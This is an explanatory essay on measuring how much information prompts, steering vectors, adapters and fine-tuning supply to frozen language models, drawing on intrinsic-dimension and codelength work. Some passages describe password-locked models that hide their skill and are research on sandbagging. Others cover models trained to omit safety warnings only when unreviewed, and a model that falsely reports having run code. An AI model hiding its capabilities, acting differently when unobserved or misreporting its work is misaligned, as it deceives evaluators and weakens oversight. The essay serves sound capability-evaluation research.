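# Measuring how much information an elicitation intervention supplies to a frozen model

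## Frozen models, elicitation and the meaning of a bit

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text. After that training, someone can still raise the model's score on a particular task, for example by writing a better prompt, attaching a small trained component, or training the weights further on worked examples. Any such step is an *elicitation intervention*. The model is *frozen* in the sense that its original weights stay fixed while the intervention adds something to the model or to its input. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, but it fits this description if the changes count as a second set of numbers added to the original ones.

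A higher score after an intervention does not show where the ability came from. Suppose models A and B each solve 10% of a set of problems, and the same training run lifts each of them to 70%. Model A could already solve such problems but gave its answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, while model B learned how to solve them from the training examples. The training run *elicited* the ability in model A and *taught* it to model B. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate these cases, because models in either case can start from the same score and improve with more data.

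Researchers have built models like A. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs as poor as those of a 1-billion-parameter model, and an evaluator running an ordinary test would have judged it bad at programming. Yet on tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution, with no password, often restored most of the hidden performance.

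Safety evaluators need to distinguish between eliciting an ability a model already has and supplying one it lacks. If a model already has a dangerous ability, anyone who finds the right prompt or a handful of examples can use it with little data and computing power. If the ability is absent, it has to come from someone who already has it. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper on measuring this difference, treats the two cases as very different risks. *The Elicitation Game*, from 2025, refers to numerous cases in which people elicited latent abilities from models, sometimes long after release. A low score before release is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the evaluator has grounds for thinking that no intervention using little data and computing power would raise it.

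Elicited abilities are harder to distinguish from taught ones than the example of A and B suggests. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if it shows the ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the ability. In their example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Those two cases are fairly clear, but a prompt with forty sample translations lies somewhere in between, and the definition does not settle whether it is reasonable.

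Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead base the distinction on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes a rare behaviour in that set common, while capability creation enlarges the set. They also warn against judging by the name of the method. Supervised training on worked answers can introduce new behaviour if the answers come from a richer source than the model itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. Measuring the information that an intervention supplies is another approach to the same problem, and it gives a numerical measure where "effectively provide" relies on judgement.

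### The interventions

The six interventions that matter here run, roughly, from the one that needs least access to the model to the one that needs most.

A prompt is text placed before the question, such as an instruction or a few worked examples. Using one requires only the ability to send text to the model and read its reply.

A soft prompt also goes in at the model's input, but it is made of vectors (lists of numbers) rather than words. A language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector before doing anything else with it. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept the model frozen and put trained vectors at the input. They trained these vectors by backpropagation, which works out how each number should change to reduce the error. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any sentence a person could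 type.

Steering vectors act further inside the model. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes a running vector called the residual stream from layer to layer, and a steering vector is a fixed vector added to that stream. A common recipe, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, is to average the model's internal activations over two contrasting groups of examples and build the vector from the contrast. The vector can also be trained directly. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on mathematics problems, and a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the untouched model and full training.

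A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a candidate answer is correct. It reads the activations without changing them. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that scoring answers from the internals of three models showed more factual knowledge than any scoring based on their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model counts as having those answers therefore depends on whether we test what it can practically produce or what a probe can identify.

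Later work suggests the gap is smaller. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with the margin between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no", in a setting with exact labels. The margin alone ranked valid answers above invalid ones with a score of 0.887 to 0.980, where chance is 0.5. A probe added 0.076 for a model of 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one of 8 billion. The problem was mostly the threshold at which the model switched from "no" to "yes", and it was repaired by correcting one number, which is about as small as an intervention can be.

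The LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) changes what the layers compute. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying vectors by large weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen matrix W and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. In practice, a constant also scales the product BA. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. In GPT-3, where d and k can both be 12,288, an unrestricted update to one matrix has about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA update has 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the frozen one. With rank 4 on two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues needed to store about 35 megabytes for each new task, compared with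 350 gigabytes for the whole model.

Full fine-tuning removes the restriction, so the update has as many trainable parameters (numbers that the intervention can change) as the model has weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

The ranking by access is only rough, because developers decide what to expose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three grades. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds activations, output probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, and white-box access adds gradients and the ability to change internal states. A company can offer fine-tuning as an online service without exposing activations, so an evaluator may well be able to fine-tune a model they cannot steer.

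### GSM8K

Many of the experiments on these interventions use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems (7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing) that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and scoring depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

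How a model sets out its answer still greatly affects its accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps.

GSM8K no longer challenges the best models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which reran a test derived from GSM8K, concludes that current models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. GSM8K is still useful for studying interventions because small open models have room to improve on it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation.

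### Bits and codelengths

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose two colleagues have the same numbered list of 1,024 prompts, and one wants to tell the other which prompt works best. The answer to "Is it in the first half of the list?" leaves 512 candidates, the next answer leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The message takes 10 bits, however long the prompt is, because both colleagues already have the text.

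Picking one of N equally likely options costs log₂ N bits. When the options are not equally likely, a good code gives short messages to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, and an outcome with probability p costs

−log₂ p bits.

A probability of 1/1,024 again gives 10 bits, a probability of one half gives 1 bit, and 0.9 gives about 0.15. Fractions of a bit make sense over a long sequence of outcomes because arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence as one message whose length is very nearly the sum of the individual bit counts.

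A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can serve as such a code. A prompt of 100 tokens, about 400 characters, takes 3,200 bits to store as plain text at 8 bits a character. If the wording is fairly predictable under the frozen model and each token needs 3 bits on average, the same prompt takes 300 bits to send to someone who has the model.

Training already computes this quantity. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. With base-2 logarithms, it equals the average number of bits needed to send a label using the model's predictions. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits. On a test with four options per question, if a model gives every option equal probability,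 sending each label takes 2 bits, or 2,000 bits for a thousand labels. If the model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, the thousand labels take about 152 bits.

Codelength is more sensitive than accuracy. A model that assigns probability 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the other three gets every question right, but its codelength is still 1.3 bits per label. A confident mistake adds much more, about 10 bits if the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.001.

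Measuring demonstrations in bits also helps explain why some tasks need far more of them than others. Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock performance on long-answer tasks with one demonstration, but needed a few hundred to recover most of the performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They suggest that a complete written answer is more informative than a choice of letter. Rough arithmetic supports this explanation. For a model that assigns equal probability to four options, each label carries 2 bits, so 300 labels carry 600 bits. A single 200-token solution carries the same amount if its tokens average 3 bits each.

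### A sender and a receiver

All the measures of supplied information are based on the same scenario. A sender and a receiver hold identical copies of a frozen model, and the sender has found an intervention that makes the model better at some task. The information supplied is the length of the shortest message that would give the receiver the improved model too.

The dictionary example shows why the answer matters for elicitation. If the model can already translate French, the sender only has to pick out the instruction to translate, which takes 10 bits on a shared list of 1,024 prompts. If it has learned no French, the sender must transmit the vocabulary. Picking one of 5,000 English words for each of 5,000 French words takes about 12.3 bits a word, or more than 61,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues give the general reason why eliciting a latent ability takes few bits. A model asked "What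 is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", or "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". It can produce all of these but lacks the information about which one the questioner wants, which a single example may supply.

Message length also relates to the reach that Li and Liu care about. If the model gives a correct solution with probability 1/1,024, random sampling will take about 1,024 attempts on average to produce it, and a sender can identify it with a 10-bit message. Each additional bit needed to identify a solution doubles the expected number of attempts.

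The sender can choose what to put in the message, and the most obvious choice is weights. The sender trains an adapter and transmits its parameters, so the message length is the number of trainable parameters times the bits used to store each one. The 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 comes to 280 million bits. Many studies count only the parameters. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of parameters that nearly matches full fine-tuning when training is restricted to a random subspace of the weights.

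The sender can transmit training labels instead. In the protocol that Donoway and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob share the starting model, the inputs and every detail of the training procedure, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label, coded with the current model's probabilities. Both then update their copies of the model identically on that label, and she codes the next label with the updated model. At the end, Bob has Alice's trained model without receiving any weights from her. This is a prequential code, and it uses fewer bits per label as the model learns to predict the labels.

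The message can also be a program, such as a short script that contains a compressed prompt, compressed training data or adapter weights and runs the frozen model with them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

These choices give very different numbers for the same improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare a 3-billion-parameter model with their largest fine-tuning dataset, which is about 30 million bits. Even compressed to one bit per parameter, a strong result for weight compression, the weight update would be a hundred times longer than the data that produced it. The difference is larger still for the steering vector of Sinii and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each. Its main effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer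 with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain, and specifying that token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 takes about 17 bits.

Every message that works sets an upper limit on the information the model needed, since someone may always find a shorter one. A short message is therefore good evidence that the intervention supplied little, but a long message alone is weak evidence that it supplied much. The limit also depends on what the two parties share beforehand, because shared material doesn't count toward the message's length. Alice and Bob share the inputs and training code, and they also shared the list of 1,024 prompts. If one entry on that list had been a French dictionary, a 10-bit message would have supplied the whole vocabulary.

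## How few trainable parameters fine-tuning needs

A sender who transmits trained weights can shorten the message by training fewer of them. The 280-million-bit size of the GPT-3 adapter reflects the rank that Hu and colleagues chose, and far fewer parameters might have worked nearly as well. LoRA is too coarse to find the minimum, since even at rank 1 it adds 24,576 parameters to a single GPT-3 matrix. Finding the minimum requires a way to train a network with any number of parameters, from one up to all of them.

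### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced such a method. Write all D weights of a network as one long vector, and let θ₀ be its value before training. The trained weights are then

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where v is a short vector of d numbers and P is a matrix of random numbers with D rows and d columns. The experimenter draws P once and leaves it alone, and training changes only v. Each entry of v works like a dial that shifts all D weights together, in fixed random proportions. With two dials, the network can reach only the points on a flat sheet that passes through θ₀, out of the whole D-dimensional space of possible weights. In general, the region it can reach is a random subspace of dimension d.

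The procedure has four steps:

1. Train all D weights in the ordinary way and record the score.
2. Pick a small d, draw P, and set v to zero, so that the network begins as an exact copy of the starting one.
3. Train v by gradient descent. Backpropagation gives the direction in which each weight should move, and multiplying by the transpose of P turns this into a direction for v.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the score reaches 90% of the score from step 1.

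The measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches the target. A receiver who has the starting weights can rebuild the trained network from v and the random seed that generated P, so the message is d numbers and a seed.

Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold for practical reasons. They also tried to measure the dimension needed to match full training exactly, but it varied widely and sometimes came close to D, because tiny differences in accuracy determined whether a run counted as a match.

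### Why a random subspace can contain a solution

A random slice through a space of 200,000 dimensions can contain a good network if the good settings of the weights form a set of high enough dimension. If there were only one good setting, the slice would almost certainly miss it, just as a random line through a room almost never passes through a particular point. But a line that isn't parallel to a wall will hit it if both extend far enough, because the wall is two-dimensional. In a space of D dimensions, a flat set of solutions with dimension s and a random subspace of dimension d almost certainly meet if d + s is at least D, and almost certainly miss each other if it is less.

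Li and colleagues illustrate this with a list of 1,000 numbers. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, up to the last hundred, which must add up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution without breaking a condition. A random subspace of dimension 10 is just large enough to meet the set of solutions, and in their search, solutions first appeared at d = 10. The intrinsic dimension therefore equals the number of conditions and doesn't depend on the length of the list.

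Large networks similarly have many more weights than the training data constrains. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalizes the idea by defining the intrinsic dimension as the codimension of the solution set, which is the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. However, the solution set of a real network is curved, and a random subspace can miss a curved set even when their dimensions add up to the number of weights. Gradient descent may also fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. The procedure therefore gives only an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which is usually too high.

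### Networks that start from random weights

Li and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their classifier had two hidden layers of 200 units and 199,210 parameters in total. It reached 90% of full performance with about 750 trained parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take up about 3 kilobytes, compared with almost 800 for the full network.

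Making the network bigger hardly changed its intrinsic dimension. Across twenty versions with different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation was probably noise. Nearly every extra weight added a dimension to the solution set.

The design of the network mattered more. LeNet, a convolutional network with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, needed only 290 parameters. Li and colleagues then scrambled the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every image. The plain network still needed 750 parameters, because it had never used information about which pixels were neighbours, but LeNet now needed 1,400. The scrambled images contain the same information as the originals, so LeNet needed more parameters because its assumption no longer helped. This is encouraging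 for using the count to study elicitation, because it shows that the count falls when a network already contains something that helps with the task.

### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the random starting weights with those of pretrained models. One was RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights and was pretrained to fill in missing words. A full matrix P for d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used the Fastfood transform, a structured random projection that doesn't require storing the matrix. For each model and dataset, they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates each time.

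In the MRPC task, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. MRPC has roughly 3,700 training pairs, and RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark on it with 207 parameters. The model needed 774 parameters on QQP, a similar task that uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000 training examples.

These totals include the output head, the small classifier that turns the model's internal vectors into a yes or a no. The head is new for each task and starts with random weights, and Aghajanyan and colleagues included it in the random subspace with the model's other weights. If they had trained it separately, the count would have been much higher. RoBERTa-Large represents a sentence with 1,024 numbers, so even a linear head with two outputs has 2,050 parameters, about ten times the reported total.

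To see what pretraining contributes, they trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base, from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, although the pretraining data didn't include the tasks' training data. They set the target score at each checkpoint by fully fine-tuning that checkpoint, so the number of parameters needed to reach the target fell even if the target was rising. Tasks that are hard for RoBERTa had higher dimensions throughout.

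Larger models also tended to need fewer parameters. On MRPC, BERT-Base needed 1,608 and BERT-Large needed 1,037, while RoBERTa-Base needed 896 and RoBERTa-Large needed 207. The same trend appeared across eight families of models, but they differed in training method as well as size, because training RoBERTa from scratch at many sizes would have been too expensive. Size made almost no difference to the number of parameters needed by the networks that Li and colleagues trained from random weights, so the trend is more likely due to what the larger models had learned in pretraining. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies used very different tasks and networks.

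Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted the intrinsic dimension as a description length. Given RoBERTa-Large, less than a kilobyte is enough to describe MRPC. They expected better pretrained models to need shorter descriptions. They called their estimates crude and thought the true numbers were probably much lower.

### Training a handful of individual parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), who later proposed excess description length, applied parameter counting directly to elicitation in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. They trained individual parameters chosen at random and left the rest fixed. In the formula above, each column of P then has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so each dial moves one parameter instead of all of them.

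They measured success as the share of a gap:

share recovered = (score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning. For a model that scores 10% before and 70% after, recovering half the gap means scoring 40%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. Common parameter-efficient methods train several orders of magnitude more. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes. It also held for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and when models could use more computing power while answering.

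A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. In terms of the logarithm of the number of parameters n, a logistic curve has the form

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)^a)

where n₀ is the number that recovers half the gap and a controls the steepness. For illustration, take a curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, which makes a about 0.64. It gives 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. Reaching 90% takes about 3,100 parameters, and reaching 99% takes over 130,000. On a curve like this there is no natural point at which the model has "enough" parameters, and the answer to how few it needs can change a thousandfold with the target.

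A small percentage of a large model's parameters can still be millions of parameters. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* used an adapter with the same percentage on 32-billion-parameter models, where 0.03% is about 10 million parameters.

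*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that training so few parameters is enough because each one helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. It adds that, if so, the relationship between parameter count and performance might help separate elicitation from teaching. It describes its counts as upper bounds on the number of parameters needed.

### From a low count to a latent ability

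Because the experimenter draws P without looking at the task, everything the training contributes has to pass through v. If 207 numbers are enough, training can't have supplied more than 207 numbers can hold, and anything else the task requires must already have been in the frozen model. I think this argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how much 207 numbers can hold or how much the task requires.

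At 32 bits each, 207 parameters take up 6,624 bits. The MRPC training set has about 3,700 yes-or-no labels, which carry at most 3,700 bits, so the size of the trained vector doesn't rule out that it stores all the information in the labels. The size is a more informative limit for QQP, where 774 parameters take up about 25,000 bits and the labels could carry up to about 363,000. Storage size probably overstates the content in both cases. When Li and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with random labels, which it could only memorize, the network needed 190,000 parameters for 50,000 labels. That is more than 120 bits of storage per label, while a random choice among ten digits carries only 3.3 bits.

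The argument also depends on P being random. Suppose someone fully fine-tunes RoBERTa-Large, then draws a straight line from the old weights to the new ones and trains only the position along that line. That one parameter recovers the full performance, but the line's direction consists of 355 million numbers that already contain what was learned from the training data, just as the shared list of prompts already contained the French dictionary.

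Even among random subspaces, the count depends on how the subspace is constructed. The figure of 207 for RoBERTa-Large comes from a version of the method that uses some of its parameters to scale each layer separately. With a single projection for the whole network, the same model needed 322. BERT-Large needed 1,037 with the per-layer scales and 2,493 with the single projection. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that the point at which training starts to succeed depends on how the random map is constructed. Changing the training signal can matter even more. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. A high count may therefore only reflect a poor search.

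A low count of trainable parameters has a different weakness, because some tasks need very little information from any source. The table's results for networks that start from random weights come from Li and colleagues, and its results for RoBERTa-Large come from Aghajanyan and colleagues.

| Starting weights | Task | All weights | Parameters for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
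| Random | Classifying digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| Random | Playing Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Random | Memorizing random digit labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 355 million | 207 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 355 million | 774 |

A network with random weights can learn to balance a pole perfectly with only four trained parameters. Learning to classify digits from random weights takes 750 parameters, and a similar number, 774, is enough for the pretrained language model RoBERTa-Large to learn to spot duplicate questions. These counts alone don't show which network had relevant knowledge before training. Most people would still say that RoBERTa-Large did, because they believe the language task is much harder to learn from scratch, but the counts don't test that belief.

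Starting weights can also make training easier without containing any ability. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a study of small image classifiers, found that the intrinsic dimension depends on how a network is initialized, even when the initial weights are untrained. Pretraining might lower the number of trainable parameters needed partly by leaving the weights in a region where gradient descent works well.

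The scoring rule can also make a small intervention look more effective than it is. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches 85% with full fine-tuning, which puts the target at 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where two thirds of the answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" already scores 67%, so reaching the target takes about half of the gain that full fine-tuning makes over that baseline. Measuring the share of the gap recovered avoids this problem, but part of the gap may be a matter of format, as when a steering vector achieved most of its effect by making one opening word more likely. A few parameters could recover that part without affecting the ability that the evaluator cares about.

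### Controls for an easy task

Evaluators need a second measurement to tell a latent ability from an easy task. Suppose a model needs 500 trainable parameters to reach 60% on a chemistry test. As a control, the evaluator can train a model of the same design that never learned chemistry, using the same data, the same kind of subspace and the same 60% target. If the control needs 50,000 parameters, the first model already had some of the ability. If it also needs about 500, the test was easy to learn. Both models need the same target score, not a percentage of each model's own best, because 90% of a poor model's best score may be very easy to reach. The most extreme control of this kind is a network frozen at random weights.

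The evaluator can instead keep the model and change the task, for example to one of similar difficulty about invented substances. If the model learns this task with equally few trainable parameters, it is good at learning with few parameters in general, and its low count on real chemistry is little evidence of what it knew before fine-tuning.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model brought out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse at reasoning, although they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. The training evidently did not supply the reasoning ability by itself. But the 32-billion-parameter model is also a better learner, so the result doesn't fully separate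 what it already knew from how well it learns.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Every model they studied could produce the behaviour in question, and they wanted to know which models already tended to produce it. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and compared the result with training all of them.

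Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in one way each, such as leaving out safety warnings, but only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Five control copies always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the two groups apart. But after 5% of the parameters were trained on open examples of the misbehaviour, each copy that already had it showed it more strongly than its control. The comparison works only within a certain range of fractions, because neither model learns anything when too few parameters are trained, and the control catches up when all of them are.

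Kane and colleagues compared tasks using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes falsely reports having run code. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score on this behaviour, but 0% on lashing out at users and on recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had never found in it. Safety training may have made those two behaviours especially hard to learn, which would exaggerate the contrast. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

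Another of Kane and colleagues' controls shows that the number of parameters needed to train a behaviour can be a poor guide to whether the model was already capable of it. Gemma3-27b-it, which is prone to expressing distress in long conversations, learned to do so readily with 5% of the adapter's parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in modern Greek. The models were already capable of the chosen behaviours, so the extra parameters presumably changed Gemma's habits. An evaluator who took the higher count as a sign of missing knowledge would have wrongly concluded that Gemma had to be taught Greek.

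## Comparing models under the same parameter budget

In the chemistry example, the evaluator fixed a target score and counted the parameters each model needed to reach it. Fixing the number of parameters and comparing the scores takes less compute. The evaluator trains the same adapter with the same data on both the pretrained model and a control, which can have random weights or be pretrained on data without any chemistry.

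If a control model has no chemistry knowledge to elicit, any improvement must come from the adapter and its training examples. The size of that improvement is an estimate of how much the intervention can supply on its own.

### A difference of differences

Let P₀ and P₁ be the pretrained model's scores before and after training, and C₀ and C₁ the control's. The part of the gain that the intervention could not have supplied alone is then

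(P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

In an invented example, an adapter raises the pretrained model's score on a four-option chemistry test from 30% to 72% and the control's from 25% to 37%. The gains are 42 and 12 points. The adapter could apparently supply 12 of the 42 points by itself, and the other 30 depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

This figure measures only hidden ability. If the pretrained model had started at 70% and risen to 80%, the result would be −2 points, even though the model knows more chemistry than the control. Most of its knowledge would have shown in its first score, leaving little room for improvement. An evaluator therefore needs all four scores as well as the difference.

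The subtraction also assumes that the adapter supplies as much information to the pretrained model as to the control. This is doubtful if the control has random weights, because the adapter would have to supply the ability to process English before it could supply any chemistry. The pretrained model already has that ability, so the same adapter might supply it with a good deal of chemistry. Some of the 30 points would then reflect the ability to process English. A control pretrained on everything except chemistry would avoid this problem, but it requires a whole pretraining run, and the filter may miss some chemistry.

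*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) also finds, in a simple mathematical model of learning, that what pretraining leaves in the weights can hinder LoRA. Its transformer experiments support the same mechanism. In such a case, the pretrained model might gain less than the control even though it has learned more. In the simplified setting of *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026), however, LoRA consistently improved on the frozen pretrained model, and it did worse when pretraining had left nothing informative in the weights.

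### Random and pretrained RoBERTa

An adapter with a high enough rank can supply all the information a task needs. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that, under mild conditions, LoRA can turn any frozen transformer into any other transformer of the same size if the rank is at least half the model's width, which is 1,792 for a model of width 3,584. This holds even if the frozen model's weights are random, so an adapter's success at that rank doesn't show what the model knew. The proof shows only that suitable adapters exist, and training may not find them. People commonly use much lower ranks, and experiments are needed to measure how much an adapter can supply at those ranks.

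Zeng and Lee ran one such experiment with RoBERTa-Base. They trained adapters of rank 2, 4 and 6 on the pretrained model and on a randomly initialized copy, using eight language tasks. At rank 2, the pretrained model scored 86.1% and the random model 52.3% on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, the two models scored 95.0% and 77.5% respectively.

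With a rank-2 adapter, the pretrained model scored 89.2% on MRPC, the paraphrase task, and the random model scored 69.1%. The random model probably did less than a point better than it would have by giving the same answer to every pair. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-Base scored 31.6% and RoBERTa-Large scored 68.4%. These scores add up to 100%, which suggests that RoBERTa-Base gave one answer to every pair, RoBERTa-Large gave the other, and the second answer is right 68.4% of the time.

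Zeng and Lee don't report the random model's scores before training. The untrained classifier on the pretrained model did no better than chance or a constant answer, and a network with random weights should do no better either. If both models start from the same score, P₀ and C₀ cancel, and the difference of differences is the gap between the final scores. That gap is 20.1 points on MRPC, 17.5 on SST-2 and 33.8 on MNLI.

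On SST-2, though, the pretrained model gained about 46 points, and the random model's result suggests that the intervention alone could have supplied more than half of that gain. A classifier can label many film reviews correctly by learning which words are favourable, but judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is much harder to learn from a few thousand examples. Raising the rank from 2 to 6 made little difference to the random model, adding at most 2.4 points on any task scored by accuracy.

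Zeng and Lee's result for the smaller RoBERTa-Base suggests that MRPC was not easy to learn from scratch. The parameter counts alone left this open, because an easy task could also explain why RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 trained parameters to reach its target.

### Small adapters on networks that know nothing

On many other tasks, a small adapter works well without pretraining. In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze a network's main weights at random values and trained LoRA adapters, the output layer and one scaling factor per layer for the random weights. Across nine benchmarks, they report 96–100% of the performance of full training while training between 0.5% and 40% of the parameters. The table gives six of their results with random weights. For the two tasks scored from 0 to 1, guessing gives 0.5.

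| Task | Type of network | Full training | Adapters on random weights | Share of parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | Plain | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4% |
| Predicting deaths in intensive care | Recurrent | 0.836 | 0.832 | 4% |
| Predicting which molecules act against HIV | Graph | 0.776 | 0.756 | 11% |
| Classifying research papers by subject | Graph | 71.9% | 70.1% | 36% |
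| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 90.8% | 87.7% | 38% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (expert = 100) | Transformer | 91.9 | 94.3 | 37% |

In these networks, training 4% of the parameters gave nearly full performance even though the other 96% were random numbers. Strong performance from training so few parameters therefore doesn't show that the frozen ones already held the ability. On MNIST, the adapters did about as well when Hazan and colleagues set all the random weights to zero, which left no base network.

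The percentages are small partly because the networks are much larger than the tasks require. The adapters for the intensive-care task had 3,482 trainable parameters, out of the full network's 92,930. When Hazan and colleagues shrank the network to 2,210 parameters and trained all of them, it scored 0.831, almost the same as the adapters. The adapters therefore had more parameters than a complete network that performed about as well. An adapter's share of the parameters is weak evidence of whether the ability was latent, because using a bigger frozen network can reduce that share.

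The headline percentages also slightly overstate the adapters' performance because they include the score that guessing would achieve. On the HIV task, the adapters reached 97.5% of the full score but recovered only about 93% of the gain over guessing.

Random weights worked much less well on harder tasks. In Flowers-102, a model must tell 102 kinds of flower apart after training on 2,040 images. Adapters on a random vision transformer reached 54.3%, while adapters on a pretrained one reached 94.0% with half the rank and therefore a smaller parameter budget. Hazan and colleagues include the pretrained result in their headline range of 96–100%, and they also list their film-review benchmark as using a pretrained model. Their descriptions of how much of the pretrained network they kept are inconsistent for both benchmarks.

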